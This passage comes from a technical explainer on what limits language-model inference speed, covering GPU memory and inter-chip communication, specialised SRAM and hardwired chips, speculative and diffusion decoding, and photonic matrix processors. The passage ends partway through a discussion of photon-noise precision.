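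The formula also shows why AI companies serve many people at once. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can use that weight for every user in the batch. Adding users increases the arithmetic but not the reading, so about 300 people can share the H100 before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Up to that point, each extra user adds almost nothing to the cost of running the chip and doesn't slow anyone down.

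Longer texts make this less favourable, because each user has a separate KV cache that the chip has to store and read. In *Serving Intelligence*, a talk on the limits of this kind of hardware, Nvidia researcher Karu Sankaralingam says that a 70-billion-weight Llama model needs 64 gigabytes of memory for one user with a text of about 4,000 tokens, and 704 gigabytes for 32 users with texts of about 128,000. A model that doesn't fit on one chip has to run on several, though memory capacity doesn't set the speed directly.

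### Splitting a model over many chips

Splitting a model across eight GPUs also cuts the time needed to read its weights by a factor of eight, because each GPU reads an eighth of them at the same time. But each GPU then has only part of every result. To finish a matrix multiplication, the GPUs have to send each other their partial sums, add them up and share the totals before any of them can go on. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce.

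A standard Transformer layer has four matrix multiplications that must run in sequence. Two are in the attention block, which draws on the earlier tokens, and two are in the feedforward block, which processes the result. When the model runs on a large group of GPUs, the GPUs exchange data at the end of each multiplication, so an 80-layer model needs 320 exchanges per token.

Erdil assumes that a message takes about 1 microsecond to go from one GPU to the next. If R GPUs form a ring, the partial sums need R − 1 hops to travel around it and the totals need another R − 1 hops to get back to everyone. Engineers divide each matrix along both its dimensions, so only about √G of a total of G GPUs take part in any one exchange. For a model with L layers this gives:

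time per token = L × 4 × 2 µs × (√G − 1) + pN/(G × B)

The second term, for reading the weights, falls as G rises. The first term, for the exchanges, grows. Here is what the formula gives for Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and 2 bytes per weight, on H100s:

| GPUs | Reading weights | Exchanges | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
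| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 160 |

Speed peaks at about 26 GPUs, regardless of cost, and a hundred GPUs would be hardly faster than eight. This estimate is crude, and a large group would do better with a tree-shaped network than a ring, but the result is close to real speeds. The fastest GPU service for this language model that Artificial Analysis recorded in 2024 ran at about 150 tokens a second.

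Faster memory therefore increases speed less than proportionally. According to *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of this work by its publisher, Epoch AI, speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Memory that is eight times faster makes the model only about twice as fast, because it shortens the reading but not the exchanges. Speed also falls roughly with the square root of model size, so a model with four times the weights runs at about half the speed.

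The delay in an exchange depends little on how much data the GPUs send. One of Nvidia's standard methods takes at least 30 microseconds on a server with eight H100s, even for a single byte. With 320 exchanges per token, that would add up to 9.6 milliseconds and limit the speed to about 100 tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of data only starts to matter in batches of 500 or more per GPU, which are too large for a fast service.

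### Nvidia's more optimistic estimate

Sankaralingam built a similar model with Michael Davies and Neal Crago to find the highest speeds that current and near-future hardware could reach. It also accounts for memory capacity, memory bandwidth, arithmetic and the delay of synchronizing chips, but its results for large groups of GPUs are much higher. For Llama 3 70B, it gives 381 tokens a second on 8 GPUs and about 2,100 on 128. For the larger Llama 3 405B, the figures are 80 and 780.

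The two models differ mainly in how long the exchanges take. At 2,100 tokens a second, each token takes 476 microseconds, which leaves about 6 microseconds for all the work in each of the 80 layers. With 128 GPUs, Erdil's formula gives over 80 microseconds per layer for the exchanges alone. The Nvidia estimate assumes that a fast switch connects all the GPUs, rather than a ring in which each GPU passes messages to its neighbour. If that estimate is right, improving the networking would increase speed far more than improving the arithmetic.

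The Nvidia model also gives high speed estimates for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. These models contain many alternative blocks, and a small router chooses a few of them each time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has 116 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion per token. Its estimated speed is 5,000 tokens a second on 128 GPUs, more than twice the estimate for Llama 3 70B, which has fewer weights but uses them all.

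Sankaralingam concludes that established technology can reach about 5,000 tokens a second per user. More memory bandwidth could double or triple the speed of current systems, but synchronization would then take up most of the time. Reaching 50,000 or 100,000 tokens a second would need new algorithms as well as new hardware. These figures are calculated ceilings, and the fastest GPU services in the first table are well below them.

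### Delays from software

Software causes some of that shortfall. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can read 64 terabytes a second. GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model, needs only about 21 gigabytes of weights per token when each weight takes 4 bits. Memory bandwidth alone would therefore allow 3,047 tokens a second, far more than GPUs achieve.

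A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. The GPU has to set up each kernel, wait for all its parts to finish and write the results to memory for the next kernel to read. These pauses hardly matter when a batch of a hundred users shares each kernel, but with only one user they can take longer than the work itself. Memory has a similar problem. Its bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but the delay before the first byte arrives has not improved.

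TileRT replaces the thousands of kernels with one large program that stays on the GPU for the whole answer. Different parts of the chip fetch weights, do arithmetic and communicate at the same time, and pass intermediate results along without sending them to memory. In tests by Shan and colleagues, TileRT was 3.6 times as fast as the best conventional software using the same 8-bit weights. Its 494 tokens a second is still about a third of what the server's memory bandwidth would allow with those weights.

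This speed limits how many people the hardware can serve. In the version that SemiAnalysis tested, TileRT handles one request at a time, so a single user occupies eight expensive GPUs. Conventional software has a milder form of the same tradeoff. In one configuration, raising the speed per user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut the total output of each GPU by a factor of roughly 30, from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

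Prices also rise faster than speed. According to Willison, in February 2026 Anthropic offered a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times faster for six times the normal price. This is probably why standard services have stayed near 50 tokens a second. The hardware could go faster, but most customers would not pay for it. Sankaralingam estimates that an operator running near top speed can get about seven times the efficiency by giving up 10% of the speed.

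### Chips that keep the weights on board

Cerebras avoids slow transfers from outside memory. Chipmakers normally cut a round silicon wafer into dozens of separate processors, but Cerebras uses the wafer as one processor, with about 900,000 small cores and 57 times the area of an H100. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, writes that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, the fast memory that other processors use for their caches. The model's weights stay in the SRAM permanently, next to the cores that need them.

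Cerebras's previous machine, the CS-3, could read this memory at 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100. Llama 3.1 70B, with 140 gigabytes of weights, would fit on four wafers, and reading all the weights would take under 7 microseconds. If nothing else took any time, the machine could produce about 150,000 tokens a second. In October 2024 it produced about 2,000, so reading the weights took little more than 1% of the time. According to Willison's notes, Cerebras had served the same model at only 450 tokens a second two months earlier on the same generation of chip, which is another sign that bandwidth was no longer the limit.

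A model that needs several wafers runs as a pipeline, with the first layers on one wafer and the following layers on the next. While the second wafer processes one user's token, the first can start on another user's. But a user's next token can't start until their current one has left the last wafer. Extra wafers make room for a larger model and more users, but they don't shorten the path each token takes.

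Groq's chips also use SRAM, but each chip holds much less of it, so a model has to be spread over many chips. Wheatley says a full rack of the Groq 3 LPX contains up to 256 chips. To keep them from waiting for each other, Groq's compiler works out the whole schedule before the model runs, so each chip's data arrives at a set time and the chip doesn't need to check for it. In Nvidia's design, GPUs read the prompt, which they can process thousands of tokens at a time, and the Groq chips help generate the answer.

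Taalas goes furthest by building the model's weights into the circuit of its HC1 chip, so the chip never has to fetch them. It keeps some SRAM for the KV cache and for small adjustments to the model. The HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens a second, or 59 microseconds per token, while an H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds just to read that model's weights. Cerebras runs the same model at about 2,000 tokens a second and Groq at about 600, according to The Kaitchup.

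The disadvantage is that the chip can only run that model. Taalas needs about two months to turn a new model into working hardware, and a better one may come out in that time. Model size is a bigger obstacle. The HC1 covers 815 square millimetres, about as much as a large GPU, and holds 8 billion weights at low precision. A leading model would need a great many such chips exchanging data. Taalas has simulated a group of chips running DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens a second. That would be 3,600 times the speed of speech for a model that can do serious reasoning, but nobody has reported measuring such a system.

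### More than one token per forward pass

All of these chips still produce tokens in order. Speculative decoding partly gets around this. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the predictions in one forward pass. It can do this because having the predicted tokens lets it compute its own token for each position in parallel. It keeps the predictions before the first wrong one and replaces that one with its own token.

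Suppose the small model guesses four tokens, and each guess has an 80% chance of being right if those before it were. The average number of tokens per pass is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

The 1 is the token that the large model supplies itself. The real gain is smaller because guessing takes time and some passages are hard to guess. Epoch AI says the method can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost and with no loss of quality. It works well because reading the weights and exchanging data are the slow parts, and one pass does each once for several tokens. The method needs more arithmetic because the large model processes some guesses that it then rejects, but the arithmetic circuits were mostly idle before.

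Diffusion language models start with a blank passage and fill in some of the positions on each pass, without following a strict order, so ten passes might be enough to complete it. Willison tried Google's DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion weights, and received 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or nearly 550 a second. The 4.4 seconds include the time to send the request and receive the reply. An earlier experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, reached 857 tokens a second.

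### Amdahl's law

How much a faster component helps depends on how much of the time it was responsible for. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the exact relation. If a part of a task takes a fraction p of the total time, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose arithmetic takes 10% of the time per token, so p = 0.1. Making arithmetic ten times faster gives S = 1/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 1.10. If arithmetic were infinitely fast, p/s would fall to zero and S would be 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the model would run about 11% faster.

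For a single user on GPUs, arithmetic takes far less than 10% of the time. In the example of Llama 3 70B on 26 GPUs, it takes about 5 microseconds out of 4.3 milliseconds, or just over 0.1%, and the GPUs do it while they wait for the weights. Infinitely fast memory would make the GPUs about 1.6 times faster, and instant exchanges between GPUs would make them about 2.6 times faster.

Arithmetic takes up a larger share of the time as engineers remove other delays. If the reading and the exchanges in that example took no time, only arithmetic would remain, and making it ten times faster would make the whole model ten times faster. Chips that store their weights on board have already moved some way in this direction. Faster arithmetic would therefore speed up a machine like the HC1 more than a GPU, though how much more depends on how much of the HC1's 59 microseconds goes to arithmetic.

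### The limit set by distance

Some delay would remain even if every chip were infinitely fast, because signals need time to travel between them. Light in an optical fibre covers about 20 centimetres per nanosecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Suppose a model needs 200 exchanges per token between chips 5 metres apart. If each exchange requires a message there and back, the signal travels 10 metres, which takes 50 nanoseconds. Two hundred exchanges take 10 microseconds, so the machine can't complete more than 100,000 forward passes a second.

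At one token per pass, that is 100,000 tokens a second, or about 30,000 times the speed of speech. Sending the signals through a vacuum instead of glass would raise the limit only to 150,000. Moving the chips closer together would raise it more. The limit is 500,000 at 1 metre and 5,000 at 100 metres, the length of a large computer hall.

Distance accounts for little of the delay in today's machines. Erdil allows 1 microsecond for a message between two GPUs, and the signal would take 25 nanoseconds, or 2.5% of that time, to travel through 5 metres of fibre. Nearly all the rest goes to preparing the message, sending it and confirming that it has arrived. Optical links can help with some of that, but they can't make the signal travel faster than light. A machine near that limit could get faster only by placing its chips closer together, exchanging data less often or getting more tokens out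 of each pass.

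## How photonic processors calculate with light

A photonic processor does the matrix multiplications of a neural network with light and usually leaves the rest of the work to electronics. It doesn't replace transistors with optical switches. Yichen Shen, who founded the photonic chip company Lightelligence, explains in Physics World's *Optical chipmaker focuses on high performance computing* that interference between light waves does the calculation in the company's chips. Shen compares this to a lens, which separates the pattern in light passing through it into component frequencies without any switching.

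The calculation is analogue. The processor represents a number by the amount of light, rather than by a string of 1s and 0s as a digital chip does, so a slight flicker in the laser slightly changes the answer.

### Multiplying with two beams

Take a layer with two inputs, 6 and 4, and two neurons. The first neuron has the weights 0.5 and 0.25, and the second has 0.2 and 0.8. The layer has to compute:

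y₁ = 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 4

y₂ = 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

The simplest photonic design represents each number by the brightness of a beam:

1. Two modulators, devices that dim a beam according to a voltage, set the brightness of two beams in proportion to the inputs.
2. A splitter divides each beam into two equal copies, one per neuron. Say the copies of the first beam carry 6 milliwatts each and the copies of the second carry 4.
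3. Each copy passes through an element that lets through a fraction of the light equal to the weight. For the first neuron, 6 becomes 3 and 4 becomes 1. For the second, 6 becomes 1.2 and 4 becomes 3.2.
4. Each neuron has a detector that catches both of its beams and produces a current in proportion to the total light. The first detector receives 4 milliwatts and the second 4.4, so the detectors do the addition.
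5. A converter turns the two currents into digital numbers.

Steps 3 and 4 take little longer than the light takes to reach the detectors. A grid with 64 inputs and 64 outputs would do 4,096 multiplications in one pass, because every weight has its own element and the light goes through all of them at once.

The element in step 3 is often an interferometer, a device that splits a beam in two and recombines the halves. All the light leaves through one exit if the crests of the two waves coincide, and none leaves that way if one wave is half a cycle behind, because crests then meet troughs. The fraction of light leaving through that exit is cos²(φ/2), where φ is the phase difference, the delay between the waves expressed as an angle. A phase difference of 90 degrees gives a weight of 0.5, and 120 degrees gives 0.25. On many chips, a heater sets the delay by warming one of the two paths, which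 slows the light there slightly.

Brightness can't be negative, but many weights are. One solution is to build two grids, one for positive weights and one for negative ones, and subtract the second result from the first.

### Interferometer meshes

Other chips represent a number by the height of the light wave, its amplitude, and treat a wave that is half a cycle out of step as negative. An interferometer with two entrances and two exits then turns the amplitudes a and b into

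a′ = a cos θ − b sin θ

b′ = a sin θ + b cos θ

where the heater sets the angle θ. This is already a 2-by-2 matrix multiplication. It amounts to a rotation and in principle wastes no light, since a′² + b′² equals a² + b². Most matrices are not rotations, but any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. A chip can therefore multiply by any matrix if it sends the light through a mesh of interferometers, then a row of elements that dim each beam by a different amount, and then a second mesh. For N beams, a full mesh needs N(N − 1)/2 interferometers, which is 6 for four beams and 2,016 for 64.

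Shen, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits*, ran a small neural network on a chip with 56 interferometers. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the 2017 journal version as the field's founding demonstration. The network had two layers of four neurons and was used to tell four vowels apart in recordings of 90 people. An ordinary computer trained it on 180 recordings. The chip then did the matrix multiplications for another 180, while electronics measured the light after each layer, applied the function f and fed the result back in. The network identified 138 vowels correctly, or 76.7%, compared with 91.7% in a simulation. Most of the error came from imprecise phase settings and detector noise.

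Shen and colleagues calculated that a network like this could run at least 100 times faster than an electronic one, because light detectors can take 100 billion readings a second, while electronic chips run at a few billion cycles a second. They based this projection on the speed of one component, and their experiment tested accuracy, not speed. They report that holding each heater at its setting takes about 10 milliwatts, which excludes the power used by the laser and the electronics.

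Going back to electronics after every layer takes time, but it is hard to avoid. The function f must be nonlinear, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single layer. Beams of light normally pass through each other unchanged, so optics is good at linear steps and poor at nonlinear ones. *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues, 2022) describes a 6 by 5.7 millimetre chip that does both and keeps the data in light from the input to the final reading. After each of the first two layers, part of every beam falls on a detector. The detector's current changes the tuning of a tiny ring that the rest of the beam passes, so bright and dim beams lose different fractions of their light.

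This chip has three layers of six neurons, with 132 adjustable settings. It learned to recognise vowels from 540 samples and classified 92.7% of 294 new ones correctly, the same as a digital network with as many weights. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* announced the journal version in December 2024. The latency of about 435 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) is an estimate of how long light takes to cross the chip, and excludes the time to set the inputs or digitize the outputs. The chip itself uses at most 9.8 picojoules per operation, which at 0.53 trillion operations a second comes to about 5 watts, most of it for the heaters.

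*LightIN*, a 2026 paper on a chip of the same name, reports an even shorter latency of 260 picoseconds for an image-recognition network. The chip multiplies 4-by-4 matrices to a precision of about 6 bits. Its stated speed of 1.92 trillion operations a second seems high for such a small matrix, since it implies 60 billion products a second at 32 operations each. The matrices are no bigger than those in Shen and colleagues' vowel experiment a decade earlier, but the chip can also switch network traffic and encrypt signals.

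### Why light can be faster

Light in a photonic processor has some speed advantage over the electrical signals in an ordinary chip, but less than the title of Aalto University's 2025 news release, *AI at the speed of light just became a possibility*, suggests. The thin wires inside a chip are slower than a cable because each signal has to charge the wire. But silicon also slows light, to less than half the speed of an electrical signal in a good cable.

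The bigger advantage is that light can complete a whole matrix multiplication in one pass. Many electronic chips for this task move the numbers through a grid of multipliers one step per clock cycle. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate that such a grid needs at least N + 1 cycles to multiply a list of N numbers by an N-by-N matrix. Three layers of 256 neurons therefore take 771 cycles, or about 1.1 microseconds on an early Google TPU, a chip of this type that runs at 700 megahertz. They predict that a photonic chip of the same size would take 5.4 nanoseconds, about 200 times less.

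Nobody has built that photonic chip, and the comparison uses an old TPU. At 2 gigahertz the electronic grid would need about 0.4 microseconds, which is still 70 times longer. Both delays grow in proportion to N, but each extra row adds about 7 picoseconds per layer to the photonic delay and a full clock cycle to the electronic one.

Light's bandwidth can increase throughput. Each colour of light can carry a new value every hundredth of a nanosecond if the electronics at both ends can keep up, but this doesn't make any single multiplication finish sooner.

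### Two large chips from industry

After working on the 2016 experiment, Shen founded Lightelligence and Nicholas Harris founded a competitor, Lightmatter. In April 2025, both companies described large photonic processors in the same issue of *Nature*.

Lightelligence's PACE multiplies a list of 64 inputs by a 64-by-64 grid of weights. Its photonic chip contains more than 16,000 optical components and shares a package with an electronic chip that controls it. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, explains how PACE works. Each input is a single bit, so its beam is either on or off. The light passes through the weights, and electronics compare each of the 64 resulting sums with a threshold. The 64 new bits this produces go back in as light, and the loop repeats until the bits stop changing.

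The loop is used to solve Ising problems, in which each item takes one of two states and each pair of items scores points either for matching or for differing. The aim is to find the arrangement with the highest total score. An example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The engineers add a little noise on purpose because it can knock the loop out of a poor solution.

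Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) report in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* that PACE takes as little as 3 nanoseconds per cycle. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* gives the optical core's delay as 150 picoseconds, a twentieth of that time.

Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) write in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that PACE solves Ising problems about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs. All five work at Lightelligence. Dumé gives a factor of 500 and a solution time of 5 nanoseconds, but 5 nanoseconds is less than two cycles, so it is probably the time for one step rather than a whole solution.

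Either way, the task favors PACE over the GPU because it is so small. A 64-by-64 product takes 8,192 operations, which an H100 at full capacity would finish in about 8 picoseconds, but the fixed delays that Erdil describes total at least 4.5 microseconds on the older A100. PACE's advantage would shrink on matrices large enough to keep a GPU busy.

Lightmatter's Envise processor runs ordinary neural networks. It has four photonic cores, each with a 128-by-128 grid of weights, in a package of six chips. To get enough precision from analogue hardware, it uses a number format in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor. This factor records the overall magnitude of the numbers, so the converters only have to handle small whole numbers. According to Liu and colleagues, the image-recognition network ResNet-18 kept 97.8% of its usual accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten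 categories, without any retraining. The processor also ran the text-classification model BERT and a program that plays Atari games.

Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports that the company's processor, including its control electronics, performs 65.5 trillion operations a second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. An H100 does about 15 times as much work on 9 times the power, so it is both faster and more efficient. Llama 3.1 8B needs 16 billion operations for one token, which would take Lightmatter's processor 0.24 milliseconds and an H100 0.016 milliseconds, not counting the time to load weights. The title of Dumé's article is therefore fair about accuracy but not about speed.

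The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second. One pass through all four cores amounts to 131,072 operations, so it completes 500 million passes a second, or one every 2 nanoseconds. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* lists a latency of 200 picoseconds per matrix-vector product, but this does not mean that each core completes 5 billion products a second. The same web page lists 262 trillion operations per watt, whereas the figures for the whole processor work out at about 0.8 trillion.

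### Many colours in one waveguide

In the example with two beams, each input needed its own path. If every input has a different wavelength, they can all share one waveguide, a channel that guides light across a chip. The input 6 might travel at one infrared wavelength and the input 4 at another. Tiny rings next to the waveguide each resonate with one wavelength and remove an adjustable share of its light. If the rings let through half of the first wavelength's light and a quarter of the second's, a detector at the end, which measures the total light at all wavelengths, receives 3 + 1 = 4, the same answer as before.

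Liu and colleagues explain that rings take up much less space than interferometers, so it is easier to fit a large grid on a chip. However, rings are sensitive to heat, because a small change in temperature shifts a ring away from the colour of light it is tuned to. Some designs store the weights in a phase-change material, similar to the coating of a rewritable disc. This material keeps its setting without power, but it switches slowly and wears out.

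A frequency comb is a light source that emits many evenly spaced wavelengths, so a processor can use many colours without needing a laser for each. The survey mentions an early accelerator that used one to reach 11 trillion operations a second. Meyer, Dijkstra and Tebeck used a comb on a chip for the processor in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, published in April 2026. With nine inputs and three outputs, it recognised 98.1% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard beginner's test, but only 72.0% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, compared with well over 90% for networks on ordinary computers.

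### Free-space optics

Free-space processors send light through the air between lenses instead of through a chip. The beams can therefore spread out in three dimensions, and a grid of weights can have as many elements as a display has pixels.

Microsoft's analog optical computer, described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025), works this way. The brightness of its 16 tiny LEDs represents the inputs. Lenses spread the light of each LED along one row of a liquid-crystal panel, where the pixels dim it according to the weights. More lenses collect the light from each column onto one of 16 detectors, which add it up. A second panel handles the negative weights. Analogue circuits then subtract the negative part, apply the function f and drive the LEDs with the result, so the signal loops without ever becoming digital.

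The machine keeps looping until the numbers settle. This suits neural networks whose answer is the state that one more pass would leave unchanged. It also limits the effect of noise, because each pass pulls the numbers back towards that state. A pass through the optics and electronics takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the networks in the experiments needed about nine passes, or 180 nanoseconds. But to get a reliable reading, Kalinin and colleagues sampled the output for 6.4 microseconds, 36 times as long as the calculation.

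The machine classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, and its labels matched those of a software simulation of the machine for 99.8% of the images. Its optical part has 256 weights, and reusing the same hardware 16 times extends this to 4,096. But an ordinary digital layer first condenses each image's 784 pixels to 16 numbers. In the 256-weight version, that layer alone has 12,544 weights, so most of the network runs on electronics.

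Kalinin and colleagues report that a software simulation of their method, not the optical machine itself, found solutions to some hard optimization problems up to 1,000 times faster than a leading commercial program. They also project an efficiency of 500 trillion operations per second per watt, over 100 times better than a GPU, for an 800-watt machine with 100 million weights. That is about 400,000 times as many weights as the optical part has now.

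### A whole matrix product in a single pass

All these designs multiply one list of numbers at a time by a matrix. A GPU often has to multiply two whole matrices, for example when it processes all the tokens of a prompt together. A photonic processor can do that one row after another, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct tensor processing with coherent light*, found a way to do it with a single flash. Their method, from a collaboration led by Aalto University in Finland, multiplies matrix A by matrix B as follows:

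1. A panel of pixels gives a wide laser beam the pattern of A, with one spot of light per number.
2. A second panel tilts the light from each row of A by a different angle.
3. Lenses that focus in one direction only pile all the rows on top of each other and spread the mixture over the full height of the beam. Every row of the beam now contains every row of A, and each still has its own tilt.
4. A third panel dims the beam according to B, so that each row of A meets each column of B somewhere in the beam.
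5. More lenses focus the light sideways, which adds up the products. A lens focuses light to a different point for each tilt, so the sums for different rows of A land in different places.
6. A camera records the whole result in one picture.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on matrices of up to 50 by 50 and found normalized errors below 0.1. They also used it to run small neural networks on images of digits and clothes, with results close to those of a GPU. They ran larger tests, including one with a 256 by 9,216 matrix, only in simulation.

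The light crosses the apparatus in nanoseconds, but the first panel refreshes only 60 times a second, so it can load a new matrix only once every 17 milliseconds. That is over 3,000 times the 4.5 microseconds the A100 takes for its smallest multiplication. The prototype performed 2.62 billion operations per joule, compared with about 1,400 billion for an H100. Zhang and colleagues built it from off-the-shelf parts to prove the principle, and they expect large gains from faster panels.

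*Single-Shot Matrix-Matrix Multiplication Optical Tensor Processor for Deep Learning* (2025) describes another method, which spreads the numbers across different colours, positions and moments. The processor multiplied a 2-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-2 matrix. A network of 292,616 weights recognised 96.4% of handwritten digits using about 20 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule) per multiplication, a figure that includes only the energy of the light.

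The table compares the time these processors spend on the calculation itself with the time before they can deliver or accept the next result.

| Processor | Size of the product | Time for the calculation | Time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 150 picoseconds (optical core) | 3 nanoseconds (full cycle) |
| Lightmatter | 128 × 128, four at once | 200 picoseconds (one product) | 2 nanoseconds (derived from throughput) |
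| Microsoft | 16 × 16, nine passes | 180 nanoseconds (optics and analogue circuits) | 6.4 microseconds (with readout) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 × 50 by 50 × 50 | a few nanoseconds (estimated light path) | 17 milliseconds (panel refresh) |

### Language models on photonic hardware

Transformers are harder to run on photonic processors than most image networks. In the attention block, both matrices in a product depend on the text, so a chip whose weights change slowly can't keep up, and a chip with permanent weights can't compute the product at all. Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* that this is one reason most photonic systems have run only small models on simple tasks.

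Their own chip, DUET, treats both numbers in a product as inputs. It relies on the identity

(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

The heat from a tiny heater rises with the square of the voltage across it. DUET applies a voltage of a + b to one heater and a − b to another, and each heater delays the light in its own branch of the circuit. Subtracting the two readings gives a signal proportional to a × b, with the correct sign even when a or b is negative. Four heaters in a row add up four products because their delays accumulate.

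DUET classified images, outlined structures in medical scans and generated content with a Transformer, but very slowly. The prototype takes in new values only 12,500 times a second. In one test, Ning and colleagues applied simple filters to a photograph of 336 by 252 pixels. At the prototype's rate, a single cell of the chip would need about a minute per filter. The figures in the paper's summary, such as 6 trillion operations a second per square millimetre, are projections for a scaled-up version.

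*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports running a Transformer on a 16-by-16 core. The model, BERT-mini, has four layers and about 11 million weights, and it sorted news articles by subject. Its matrices are far bigger than the core, so the system cut them into 16-by-16 tiles and processed the tiles in sequence. The core did all the main multiplications, including those in the attention blocks. The model's answers had much the same distribution as those of the electronic version, and both versions most often confused business news with science and technology. Tiling lets a small core run a model of any size, but it gives up part of the benefit of a single pass, because a 256-by-256 matrix makes 256 tiles and each tile needs its own pass.

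Lightmatter's processor has also generated text by running NanoGPT, a very small language model trained on a collection of Shakespeare's writing. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024), an optical processor helped train larger networks by computing random mixtures of the error, which the method uses to correct all the layers at once. The optical processor does only this step of training, and the trained model runs without using light.

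Llama 70B appears to be the largest model that any photonic processor has run. In *A first for optical compute* (2026), Lumai announced in April that its server, Iris Nova, runs both the 8-billion-weight and the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama in real time. Lumai grew out of research at the University of Oxford and uses free-space optics. An optical unit does the heavy matrix calculations, and digital processors handle control and software. The announcement doesn't give a speed in tokens per second or the share of the work the optical unit does.

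A model with seventy billion weights has over 6,000 times as many as BERT-mini, but about a fourteenth of the trillion in MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the largest open model in the previous section's speed comparison. OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-6 Astra. The gap in ability is greater than you would expect from size alone, because the Llama models of this size date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

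Lumai recommends Iris Nova mainly for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the prompt. The model can process many tokens together during prefill, so arithmetic limits the speed rather than memory bandwidth. Iris Nova could therefore shorten the wait before the first word of an answer, especially after a long prompt, but it would do much less to speed up the rest of the answer, which the model generates one token at a time.

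## What holds photonic processors back, and where light is already used

Light crosses the core of a photonic processor in a fraction of a nanosecond, but none of the processors described so far has a measured speed in tokens per second that beats a GPU's. In *The physics of optical computing*, Cornell physicist McMahon (2023) explains that the speed of light itself contributes little, because silicon slows light to about the speed of a signal in the wires on a circuit board. McMahon expects any real advantage to depend on at least one of three other properties of light: its enormous bandwidth, the great number of beams that can work side by side, and its ability to pass through a calculation with almost no loss of energy. But a working machine also needs converters, memory and nonlinear steps, which use up much of the advantage.

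### Converting between electricity and light

A language model's weights, prompt and answer are all stored in electronic memory, so each number must pass through a digital-to-analogue converter and a modulator to enter the optics. On the way out, an amplifier strengthens the detector's weak current and an analogue-to-digital converter measures it.

These parts are much slower than the optics. McMahon gives the example of an optical processor with a bandwidth of 100 terahertz, fed by converters that run at only 10 gigahertz. Without careful design, the processor would use one ten-thousandth of its capacity.

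The electronics also use most of the energy. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, collected figures for good existing components:

| Step | Energy per number (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Read an input from on-chip memory | 2.4 |
| Convert it to a voltage, at 5 bits | 10 |
| Amplify the detector's signal | 2.4 |
| Convert the signal to a number, at 7 bits | 3.2 |
| Store the result | 2.4 |
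| Total | 20.4 |

They estimate that an electronic processor such as the A100 uses 0.3 picojoules for one multiplication and its addition. Getting one number into the optics and one result out therefore takes as much energy as 68 of these operations.

The best way to offset the energy used by conversions is to do more calculations with each number once it has been converted to light. Multiplying a list of N numbers by an N-by-N matrix takes N conversions into light and N back out, but N² multiplications. At N = 64, the conversions use about 1,300 picojoules and electronic multiplications would use about 1,200, so light saves no energy. At N = 10,000, the conversions use 0.2 microjoules and electronic multiplications would use 30, almost 150 times as much.

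This break-even point is optimistic, because the calculation counts only converters and on-chip memory and assumes all the weights are already in place. McMahon, who co-wrote *Optical Transformers*, thinks optical processors will probably need N above 10,000 to beat electronics on throughput or energy.

Some tasks avoid half the conversions because their input is already light. An optical processor could work directly on light from the scene in front of a self-driving car or under a microscope, and pass only a condensed result to the electronics. McMahon expects optical matrix multipliers to outperform electronic ones first in applications like these. Text for a language model arrives as bits, so it still has to be converted to light.

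### Precision

Even a perfect detector gives a slightly uncertain reading, because light arrives in photons and the photons arrive at random. If the average is n photons, a typical count is off by about √n. The signal is then n/√n = √n times as large as the noise. To tell apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit number, the noise at full brightness should be no more than one level:

√n = 256, so n = 256² = 65,536 photons

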